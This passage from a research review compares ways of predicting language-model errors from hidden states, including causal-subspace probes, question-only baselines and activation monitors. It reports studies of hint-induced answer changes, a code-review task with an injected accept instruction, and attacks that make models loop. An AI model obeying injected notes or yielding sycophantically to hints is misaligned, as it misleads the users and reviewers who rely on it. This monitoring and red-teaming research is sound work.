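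They argue that failed attacks can still cause excessive reflection, citing a case where GLM-4.7-Flash kept questioning a calculation it had already settled. If so, the errors are in the new labels. But a classifier that had only learned to recognise the attack would produce the same result. The other attack, LoopLLM, gives somewhat better evidence. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right about 80 percent of the runs that looped and 85 percent of those that didn't, so it could tell outcomes apart within a single source. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it was right about all the runs that looped but only a third of the others.

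The predictor could also use length as a shortcut. A run counts as a loop only if it reaches the limit of about 16,000 tokens, while normal runs averaged between 639 and 2,702 tokens, depending on the model and the category. Late in a run, the number of tokens alone would therefore identify most loops. Zhang and colleagues reply that the warning often comes while the run is still a normal length. For questions with a missing premise, the combined probability of excessive reflection and looping passed 0.5 after 450 tokens on average, and the repetition began after 4,447.

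This suggests the classifier uses more than length. But the averages include only attacks that succeeded, so they don't show how many normal runs would have triggered an equally early alarm. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a classifier that uses only length or only the text. A comparison at equal lengths, like the one Ivanova and colleagues made for the end of reasoning, would show how much the attention features add.

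## The case for features that drive the answer

A shortcut stops working when new data break its link to the behaviour. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that predictors should rely on the features a model uses to compute its answer. The model's weights link these features to the answer, and the weights stay the same when the data change.

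The assumption is that a model gets a task right because it has a systematic method for it. A predictor can then check whether the model still uses that method on an unfamiliar input. If it does, the answer is probably right.

### Copying part of a hidden state

The search for these features starts with a hypothesis about how the model finds the answer. For example, the model should complete "Then, Anna and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to" with "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Earlier interpretability research suggests that models work out whether this name came first or second in the opening pair, then output the name in that position.

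To find where the model stores the position, researchers use another sentence, in which Maria and Paul were working and Maria gives the book. The answer there is Paul, the second name. They copy part of this run into the run about Anna and Tom. If that part holds only the position, the model should answer "Tom", the second name there. Tom is the wrong answer to the original sentence and doesn't appear in the other one, so if the model answers "Tom", the copied part must contain the position and not a name.

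Huang and colleagues find the part to copy with a procedure called distributed alignment search:

1. Run the model on both inputs and record a hidden state from each, at the same layer and at corresponding tokens. The input whose run will change is the base, and the other is the source.
2. Replace part of the base's state with the corresponding part of the source's state, using the formula below.
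3. Continue the base's run through the remaining layers and record the answer.
4. Adjust the matrix R to make the answer that the hypothesis predicts more probable, and repeat with other pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length one that define a subspace, a limited set of directions within the hidden state. Multiplying by Rᵀ measures how the two states differ along these directions, and multiplying by R turns the result back into a full-sized vector. For example, if a hidden state has two numbers and the subspace is the first axis, a base of (2, 5) and a source of (−3, 1) give (−3, 5). In a real model the relevant directions rarely line up with single components, so the procedure has to learn them.

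Huang and colleagues trained R on 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model had answered correctly. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which copying produces the predicted answer. A value near 1 means the subspace controls the answer.

### From control to prediction

Counterfactual simulation uses the new input as the source for several fixed bases and checks whether they change their answers as they should:

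score(s) = (1/B) Σ_b p_(b←s)(y_b)

B is the number of bases, and p_(b←s) gives base b's answer probabilities after it receives the source's part of the state. The answer y_b is the one base b should then give, judging by the model's own answer to the new input. If the model answered the new input with the second name, every base should switch to its second name. If four bases do so with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, the score is 0.90, so the model's answer is probably right. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.30, the score is only 0.50, which suggests that the model never clearly computed the position.

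Value probing avoids the extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value, here "first" or "second", using only the state's coordinates in the subspace, Rᵀh. The score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A score of 0.98 suggests that the model's answer is correct, while 0.55 suggests that it is unreliable.

Both methods learn only from inputs that the model answered correctly, whereas an ordinary correctness probe also needs wrong answers. This helps on tasks where errors are rare. But both methods need a plausible hypothesis about how the model solves the task, and counterfactual simulation needs one extra run for every base input.

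### Five tasks with changed prompts

Huang and colleagues tested these predictors on Llama 3 8B, using five tasks. In four of them, the model had to complete sentences with the right name, decide whether a price lies within a range, name the country a city is in, or answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the fifth, it was told not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter, and a user asked which book a passage came from. An answer counted as correct if it revealed no such knowledge.

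The prompts for each task were changed in two ways that left the correct method the same. The table shows one of these changes per task, with the AUROC before and after. The confidence figures are the best of four variants, and both correctness probes were trained directly on right and wrong answers.

| Task and change | Output confidence | Correctness probe, last prompt token | Correctness probe, causal variable | Value probe | Counterfactual simulation |
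|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, other currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.955 → 0.693 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese poets | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.914 → 0.806 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Countries, misleading examples | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.895 → 0.917 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
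| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.940 → 0.650 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 tests on changed prompts. One exception was the Harry Potter task with longer passages, where it scored 0.860 and the probability of the answer tokens scored 0.931.

The two correctness probes test the argument most directly, because they apply the same method to different features. On prices, names and countries, the probe on the causal variable did better after all six changes. On MMLU and the Harry Potter task, the causal variable is at the last prompt token anyway, and the two probes scored within 0.002 of each other. Rewording the Harry Potter question lowered both scores from 0.94 to 0.65, so using causal features doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer. The names task also provided a clear counterexample when the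 sentence became a question about a story, where a probe on features outside the causal variable scored 0.749 and the probe on the variable itself scored 0.665.

How a predictor uses the features matters as much as which features it uses. The value probe did much worse than counterfactual simulation on names and countries, although both relied on the same variable. This may be because counterfactual simulation moves the variable into a familiar prompt before reading the answer, which removes much of what was unusual about the new input.

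Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, which probably makes the advantage look larger than it would be under milder shifts. In the misleading version of the countries task, the prompt gives two example cities from one country and then asks about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and output confidence predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, which the main comparison uses, accuracy fell the most, and output confidence scored 0.739 while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

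### The test on code

Campos and colleagues applied both methods to their two targets, whether a program is correct and whether the model's Yes-or-No verdict on it is right. The causal variable is the verdict. They learned a six-dimensional subspace from programs that the model had judged correctly, so that copying the subspace from one run to another would transfer the verdict. Counterfactual simulation used 16 bases. The value probe's score was how far its probability for Yes was from one half.

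The table shows AUROC for verdicts, averaged over Python, C++ and Java. The new-language columns average all six ways of training on one language and testing on another.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
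| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the ordinary probe lost 9 points when the language changed and the value probe lost 3. On average, the value probe beat the best non-causal predictor for each language pair by 0.042, with a 95 percent interval from 0.021 to 0.063. In 13 of 18 comparisons, most of the layers tried for the value probe did better on the new language than the ordinary probe's best layer, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the ordinary probe's result.

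gpt-oss-20b normally reasons before answering, but here it had to answer directly. For this model, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one. The value probe scored below the ordinary probe both before and after the language change.

Every predictor of verdicts did worse when the benchmark changed. From LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, all three trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder fell below 0.49, while output confidence scored 0.552. In the opposite direction, the value probe scored 0.695, output confidence 0.669, and the ordinary probe 0.516. The causal subspace therefore had a large advantage over the ordinary probe but only a small one over output confidence, which requires no training. For gpt-oss, every method scored between 0.47 and 0.61 in both directions. A developer could not rely on any of these methods to decide which verdicts to trust on a new benchmark.

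The causal methods had no advantage in predicting program correctness. When the language changed, the value probe scored 0.810 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.790 for the ordinary probe and 0.755 for output confidence. But a direction that Campos and colleagues based on the differences between passing and failing programs for the same problem scored 0.799. The value probe was 0.010 behind the best non-causal method for each language pair for Qwen3-Coder, and 0.068 behind for gpt-oss. No trained method was significantly better than output confidence for gpt-oss.

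Output confidence was also hard to beat when the benchmark changed. The probability that Qwen3-Coder assigned to "Yes" predicted program correctness with an AUROC of 0.650 on BigCodeBench and 0.815 on LiveCodeBench. Value probes trained on the other benchmark scored 0.642 and 0.815. A developer with no labelled examples from the new setting would do about as well using the model's own probability as using a probe trained elsewhere.

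### Difficult problems and faulty programs

These AUROC figures pool programs from many problems, so differences in difficulty alone can raise them a lot. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, getting nine right on the easy problem and one right on the hard one. A predictor that knows only each problem's difficulty gives all ten easy-problem programs a score of 0.9 and all ten hard-problem programs a score of 0.1.

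There are ten correct and ten incorrect programs, which makes 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the correct program is for the easy problem and the incorrect one for the hard problem, so the predictor ranks them properly. In 18 pairs both programs are for the same problem and have the same score, and each tie counts as half a success. In the remaining pair, the correct program is for the hard problem, so the predictor ranks it below the incorrect one. The pooled AUROC is

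(81 + 18 × ½ + 0) / 100 = 0.90

A predictor that gives every program for the same problem the same score has an AUROC of 0.50 within each problem, because every pair is tied. It can still help a developer decide which problem's programs to test first.

Campos and colleagues found a similar gap in their results. All the trained methods had a within-problem AUROC between 0.616 and 0.618 when predicting Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language. The value probe's pooled advantage therefore came from recognising problems on which the model is an unreliable judge, since it was no better than the other trained methods at picking out individual misjudged programs. For gpt-oss, the ordinary probe was best within problems, at 0.652, followed by counterfactual simulation at 0.635 and the value probe at 0.576.

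Predictions of program correctness in a new language were no better when comparing programs written for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, the best method on this comparison was output confidence, which scored 0.629. For gpt-oss, the trained methods had scored between 0.69 and 0.78 on the same comparison in the language they were trained on, so they had learned to tell correct programs from incorrect ones but lost much of that ability when the language changed.

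A predictor can achieve a high pooled score without any program to examine. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the last token of the problem, before the model had written any code. On the language it was trained on, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a probe that read the state after the model had processed the finished program. Within problems, the early probe scored 0.514, close to chance. A probe at the last token of the code scored 0.620 within problems and 0.895 pooled. For gpt-oss, the early probe's pooled score was only 0.720, so that model's results depend more on the programs.

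Campos and colleagues tested whether agreement among several attempts at a problem, a plausible measure of its difficulty, could predict whether at least half of the attempts would pass. They used EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states vary between attempts. On LiveCodeBench, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.504 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.877 for output confidence averaged over the same attempts. On BigCodeBench, EigenScore's AUROC rose to 0.658, slightly below the 0.670 for confidence.

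### Why control doesn't guarantee prediction

A subspace that controls the verdict does so whether the verdict is right or wrong. Suppose a model is equally sure that two programs work, but one of them has a bug. The two hidden states encode an equally firm Yes, so either one would make the bases' answers Yes in counterfactual simulation, and the value probe would give both the same high score. These methods can detect an error only if the model encodes its wrong verdicts less clearly than its right ones.

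The results for gpt-oss fit this explanation. In layers 17 to 21, copying the learned subspace produced the intended verdict 91 to 95 percent of the time, but value probes on these subspaces scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than probes on random subspaces. In layers 11 and 13, copying worked 54 to 64 percent of the time, and the probes scored 0.56 to 0.68. The verdict may already be fixed by the later layers, so that right and wrong verdicts look equally firm. This pattern isn't general, because the Qwen3-Coder subspaces with the strongest control over the verdict remained informative.

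Huang and colleagues found the same problem on their own tasks. Features with more control over the answer usually predicted correctness better, but this pattern did not hold once control was nearly perfect. Some early layers strongly influenced the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes the variable there just as easily when its final answer will be wrong.

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe's small size alone can't explain its robustness, because the choice of directions also matters. A probe with six inputs has far fewer ways to fit accidental features of the training data than one with thousands, so Campos and colleagues trained value probes on three random six-dimensional subspaces at the same layer. In a new language, these scored between 0.48 and 0.61, while the learned subspace scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

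However, the learned subspace was trained on labelled examples, and the random ones were not. A subspace trained on the same examples to distinguish Yes from No, without any copying between runs, might have transferred just as well. The two probes also differ in their training task. The value probe is trained to identify the verdict, and its confidence is used as the score, while the ordinary probe is trained to predict which verdicts were right. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of causal features.

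Other experiments show that a feature can predict well without driving the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder to split hidden states into features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features on only the probe's list changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. On statements not used to rank the features, the gap was smaller, with 12 percent of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only ones. Tiwari and colleagues did not test whether a probe restricted to the shared features would transfer better.

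In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), the most general direction distinguished true from false statements in every domain tested, but steering Llama 3.1 8B along it made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers to 1,024 factual questions. Steering along most of the directions that worked in only one domain made it slightly better. Ying and colleagues suggest that the test favours these narrow directions because many of them came from factual data, while the general direction also reflects sycophancy. Still, a direction can evidently predict well across domains without having a helpful causal effect. Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their attempts to repair reasoning with an error probe's direction mostly failed.

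In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other also requires the parentheses to be properly nested. Only the first rule accepts "))((", which has equal counts but is not properly nested. Models in which certain attention heads tracked nesting errors on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new ones.

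Li and colleagues then forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. In models with one type of error-tracking head, this weakened the nesting rule on new strings, as expected. In models with another type, it strengthened the rule, so the attention pattern had been weakening the behaviour it predicted. These forecasts don't identify individual wrong answers, but they do predict which rule a model follows on new data, using features that don't cause that behaviour.

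The same experiment reveals a weakness in the argument for causal features. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A feature's influence on the training data may therefore be a poor guide to its influence on other data, although Huang and colleagues' argument depends on that influence persisting.

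### What would settle the question

A decisive test would compare two subspaces of the same size, at the same layer, trained on the same labelled examples and scored the same way. Researchers would choose one because copying it changes the answer, and the other because it predicts the answer. If the causal subspace transferred better across several models and kinds of shift, its causal role would be the likely reason. Campos and colleagues partly do this by comparing against random subspaces, but those are too weak a baseline.

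The test should also repeat the copying on the new data. Huang and colleagues' explanation would gain support if a predictor works where its subspace still controls the answer and fails where it no longer does. If prediction and control vary independently, the causal search may just be an effective way of finding a small set of useful features. For tasks with several attempts at each problem, scoring predictions within each problem would show whether any advantage goes beyond recognising difficult problems.

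Deleting a probe's direction and checking whether the behaviour changes would be a poor test of whether the model needs the information the probe reads. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that the deletion doesn't remove that information, so unchanged behaviour can't show that the model doesn't need it. The paper recommends training a new probe on the altered states to check whether the information is still there. In every pretrained model it examined, the layer where a probe worked best differed from the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage.

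Neither Huang and colleagues nor Campos and colleagues included a predictor that uses only the text. On the price task, a reader could check the model's answer by comparing three numbers. So even if causal features clearly predicted better than other hidden-state features, they might not contain anything that a capable reader could not work out from the text.

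## Whether hidden states tell more than the text

A probe may score well because it uses privileged information, such as whether this model has stored a particular fact. It may also score well because the hidden states encode the prompt well, and any capable reader could learn from the prompt alone that questions about obscure villages are hard. To distinguish these explanations, researchers compare probes with predictors that have no access to the model.

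Most of these comparisons concern whether an answer will be right. Kazei gives a reason to expect little privileged information about correctness. It depends on how the answer relates to the world, and a model can answer without representing that relation. But refusing is the model's own decision, so its late hidden states must encode it. This fits his finding that probes had a clearer advantage in predicting refusals than in predicting correct answers.

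### A small encoder that receives only the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the question. They use Sentence-BERT, an encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into an embedding, and train a classifier on the embeddings to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The encoder is too small to know many facts and has no access to Llama, so they attribute its score to the question and the rest of the probe's score to the model:

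model's contribution ≈ AUROC(hidden-state probe) − AUROC(question classifier)

The question classifier had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six collections of questions. The format of a question can help predict whether Llama will be right. In the Mintaka collection, Llama was right on 73 percent of yes-or-no questions but only 40 percent of those with a numerical answer. Faulty answer keys can also make errors predictable. In the ParaRel collection, the only answer counted as correct for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong, a pattern unrelated to Llama's knowledge.

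ParaRel also allows a test on new domains, meaning kinds of question absent from the training data. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3 8B. For the confidence figures, the model had to answer in one word, so that its first token would reflect the answer and not the opening of a sentence.

| Predictor | Same domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Question embedding | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.888 | 0.703 |
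| Output confidence | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Probe and output confidence | 0.890 | 0.761 |

Seo and colleagues conclude that published results rely heavily on information in the question. On familiar domains, the probe scored only 0.06 higher than an encoder that had no information about Llama. On new domains both scores fell, but the probe's lead grew to 0.13. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved probes and question embeddings from trivia to other data.

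The subtraction is only a rough estimate of privileged information. Some of the 0.13 could still come from the question, because the small encoder misses useful information that a larger model would capture, such as which people and places are famous. The estimate can also be too low, because when the question and the model's memory both indicate that an answer will be wrong, the formula attributes that signal entirely to the question.

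### Other language models as predictors

A full-sized language model that reads only the text is a stronger baseline. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which questions from the MMLU exam benchmark each of the two models would answer correctly. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

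These two figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Llama answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so two predictors that had learned nothing and always predicted "correct" would also have tied, with about the same accuracy.

When the predictors also received the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5 percent of MMLU questions correctly. A predictor that knows the right answer can check the one it is given, so any privileged information matters less.

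Their evidence that correctness can be predicted from outside the model is stronger. They trained Qwen3 8B on the past answers of eight models, then had it judge new answers. It predicted which of Qwen3 8B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3 8B's own past answers. It reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had not seen in training, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's past answers.

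The general predictor had about eight times as many training examples as each specialised one, which probably explains part of its lead. But a predictor that transfers to an unfamiliar model can't depend on that model's internal states. When the predictors saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Even without the answer, training on several models improved accuracy by 2 percentage points, which suggests that different models tend to get the same questions wrong.

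### Recalling a fact and being right

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, question what the probes detect, arguing that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This answer is wrong, but the model reaches it in much the same way as a correct one. For someone it knows nothing about, the model may name a city without drawing on any such association.

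Cheang and colleagues separated these kinds of error by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers.

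A probe on the last token's hidden state detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated ones with only 0.69. The answer's probability scored 0.86 and 0.49, respectively. Wikipedia page views for the subject, which can be counted without access to the model, scored 0.87 and 0.48. Most of the probe's success on unassociated errors could therefore come from recognising obscure subjects.

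Associated errors are the more interesting case for privileged information, because confidence and popularity were useless for them, while the hidden states still contained a weak signal (0.69 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral 7B). These errors are hard to detect partly because they are defined as errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found the same similarity between these errors and correct answers when they corrupted hidden states directly.

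Their conclusion doesn't rule out privileged information. Which facts a model has stored depends on its training, and an outside reader can only guess which ones from how well known the subject is. A probe that detects recall may therefore be using information that is available only inside the model, even if it can't detect truth.

### Predicting one model from another's hidden states

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than other models' representations of the same question. The researchers gave the same questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of each question. They then trained linear probes to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly, using the target's own states, another model's states, or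 embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The target's own states should give the best predictions only if they contain information about its correctness that the other sources lack.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage over another model's. A supplementary comparison added the larger Qwen3 32B as a possible source of states. On three collections of factual questions, Llama's and Qwen2.5's own states scored between 0.012 below and 0.002 above the best states from another model. Gemma's own states were ahead by 0.017 to 0.021, but they were also usually the best source for predicting the other models, so their lead may reflect a better encoding of questions in general. On mathematics, other models' states matched the target model's own.

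Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models can hide privileged information on such tests. Their models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. Suppose two models agree in this way on 80 of 100 questions, and a probe of the second model's states perfectly predicts whether that model will be right. The same predictions will be correct for the first model 80 times, even though the probe has no information about the first model.

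To remove this advantage, they tested the probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. Knowing how hard a question is for models in general helps little on this subset. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained on the subset alone could have learned to detect the other model's success and predict the opposite for the target.

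The table shows the AUROC of the target's own states minus that of the best other model's states on the disagreement subset, averaged over layers. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
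| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

The significant advantages, all on factual questions, are between 0.015 and 0.034. Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5 percent, but this figure is in a different unit, the share of the possible improvement that the target's own states achieve:

gap closed = (own − other) / (1 − other)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 closes 6.8 percent of the gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best other model's states and 0.53 for Gemma's own. By the same calculation, the target's own states scored roughly 0.49 to 0.57 in all the significant cases. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the significant advantages to between 0.030 and 0.081, but the scores stay below 0.6. A developer could hardly use such a probe to decide which of two disagreeing models to trust.

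The disagreement subset also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage. On these questions one model succeeds and the other fails, so any information specific to the other model's success predicts the wrong outcome for the target. In the example above, a probe that predicted the second model's success perfectly would be wrong about the target on all 20 questions where the models disagree. For Llama on TriviaQA, the probe on the target's own states scored only about 0.50, and the probe on the other model's states scored slightly less. The difference is still evidence that hidden states contain information specific to one model, but it overstates how much that information improves predictions of the target.

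### Why facts differ from mathematics

Ashuach and colleagues attribute the advantage on facts to memory. Two models of similar ability may have learned different facts, and whether a model has stored a fact can affect its hidden states before it begins to answer. In mathematics, difficulty depends more on the structure of the problem, which every model processes. The advantage on facts was close to zero in the early layers, became consistently positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers, and then grew. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that models pass information about the subject to the last token in the middle layers.

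Another experiment suggests that familiar names matter a great deal to the probes' predictions. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and put these into a sentence such as "This text discusses [Concept A] and [Concept B]". They then trained probes on the target model's states for that sentence to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. These probes retained 54 to 75 percent of the original probes' advantage over guessing on the factual collections and 76 percent on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" indicates a hard topic. On GSM1K, which contains school-level word problems, they fell to chance. Because the target model processed the names, the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's own memory of a subject from that of the subject's general fame.

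The results on mathematical questions are less clear than those on factual ones. If every model's hidden states reflect difficulty equally well, the differences should be near zero, as they are on MATH. But on GSM1K, other models' states often predicted better than the target's own, by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layer for the three smaller models. GSM1K's disagreement subsets contain only 142 to 216 questions, so some of this may be chance.

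The probes also read the states before the model began its calculation. An error may depend on a step the model hasn't yet taken, and no probe could detect such an error from those earlier states. The lack of an advantage on mathematics therefore doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues' claim about states recorded during a solution.

### Original runs and altered copies

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) ask whether predicting an action requires the hidden states from the run that produced it, or whether states from another, similar run of the same model are good enough.

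In the main task used by Oldfield and colleagues, a model reads a personal anecdote and decides whether its author was in the wrong. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The model answers A or B without reasoning first. Oldfield and colleagues keep only the runs that gave the hinted answer, and label a run positive if the model gave the other answer without the hint. They always take the more probable answer instead of sampling one, which avoids the random labels that make many hint experiments hard to interpret.

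Oldfield and colleagues use a monitor that is more flexible than a linear probe. It is a small set of extra weights in the model's own layers, which switch on only after the conversation ends. The monitor is then asked, in a further message, whether the answer would have changed without the hint. To respond, it can use the stored results of the original computation at every layer and token. To check that it could read information missing from the text, they either added a random vector to a hidden state or subtracted it, and monitors learned to tell which.

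They then trained separate monitors on three altered copies of each run. All had to predict the label of the original run:

- In the paraphrased copy, GPT-5.4 nano had reworded the anecdote.
- The reformatted copy kept every word but packed the whole conversation into a single user message.
- The re-prompted copy kept the words and the format but began with a notice that the conversation was a replay.

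The table shows AUROC on the anecdotes, averaged over five repetitions with different splits of the data:

| Predictor | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own report, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor on paraphrased copy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor on reformatted copy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
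| Monitor on re-prompted copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run was always best, but it beat the strongest copy by only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the 95 percent interval for this difference included zero. The five repetitions reuse the same pool of anecdotes, so the intervals may be too narrow.

Results were similar on a second task, in which a model reviews a proposed code change and an injected note tells it to accept. Oldfield and colleagues could test only two models on it, because the larger ones almost always accepted the change or almost always rejected it. The original run's advantage over the strongest copy was 0.011 for Qwen3 14B and 0.009 for Gemma 4 12B.

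### How close the model was to the other answer

The logit margin does well on the anecdotes with no training at all. It is a form of output confidence that compares the two possible answers:

margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)

If the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.55 and the other answer 0.45, the margin is −0.20. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is −4.60. A higher margin means a closer decision, so the hint is more likely to have changed the answer. The margin alone scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on the original run, 0.013 to 0.046 below the monitor. It was less reliable on the code changes, scoring 0.56 for Qwen3 14B, compared with 0.94 for the monitor, and 0.82 for Gemma 4 12B, compared with 0.80 for the monitor.

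Other researchers have found that hidden-state predictors overlap heavily with output confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, reports that controlling for confidence removed an average of 60 percent of the probes' signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to a predictor that already used output information raised its AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

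The comparison on the anecdotes shows that the margin between the answer probabilities, a single number from the original run, can be almost as useful as a monitor with access to all the layers. A saved transcript doesn't contain those probabilities, so the margin's success isn't evidence that reading the text works.

The margin was least reliable where a small change in wording changed the model's behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues picked out the test examples whose label differed between the original and the paraphrase, about 13 to 17 percent of the anecdotes, depending on the model. The margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these examples than on the rest. Every predictor did worse on them, but the monitor on the original run did best for all four models, and its lead was often larger than on the full test set.

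A likely reason is that the model is close to undecided in these cases, so its answer depends on details that a summary of the anecdote would leave out. The selection also puts the monitor at a disadvantage on the paraphrased copy, because the hidden states from that copy may correctly reflect what the model would do with the new wording, which in these cases is by definition the opposite of what it did with the old.

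In an experiment with Qwen3 14B, monitors read a run without a hint and predicted whether a given hint would have changed the answer. They again predicted better with access to the original run than with the copies, so the advantage doesn't depend on observing the model as it follows a hint.

### Rereading by the same model

Oldfield and colleagues passed every altered copy through the target model, so the monitors on the copies also used that model's hidden states. The small advantage of the original run therefore doesn't mean that text is almost as good as hidden states. For example, if a model is unusually lenient towards people who break promises, this will affect its states when it reads either the original anecdote or a reformatted copy. A monitor could learn about the leniency from either, but an outside reader might not know about it.

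The experiment therefore measures the value of one particular run. A text-only baseline would measure the value of access to the model, but the table doesn't include one. The model's own report is a poor substitute because the model, unlike the monitors, was not trained to make these predictions.

The result is still useful to developers who didn't save the hidden states, because they can recover them by passing the transcript through the model again. When Oldfield and colleagues did this with the exact original tokens, monitors performed almost identically to those trained on the live run.

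### Common ground and a missing comparison

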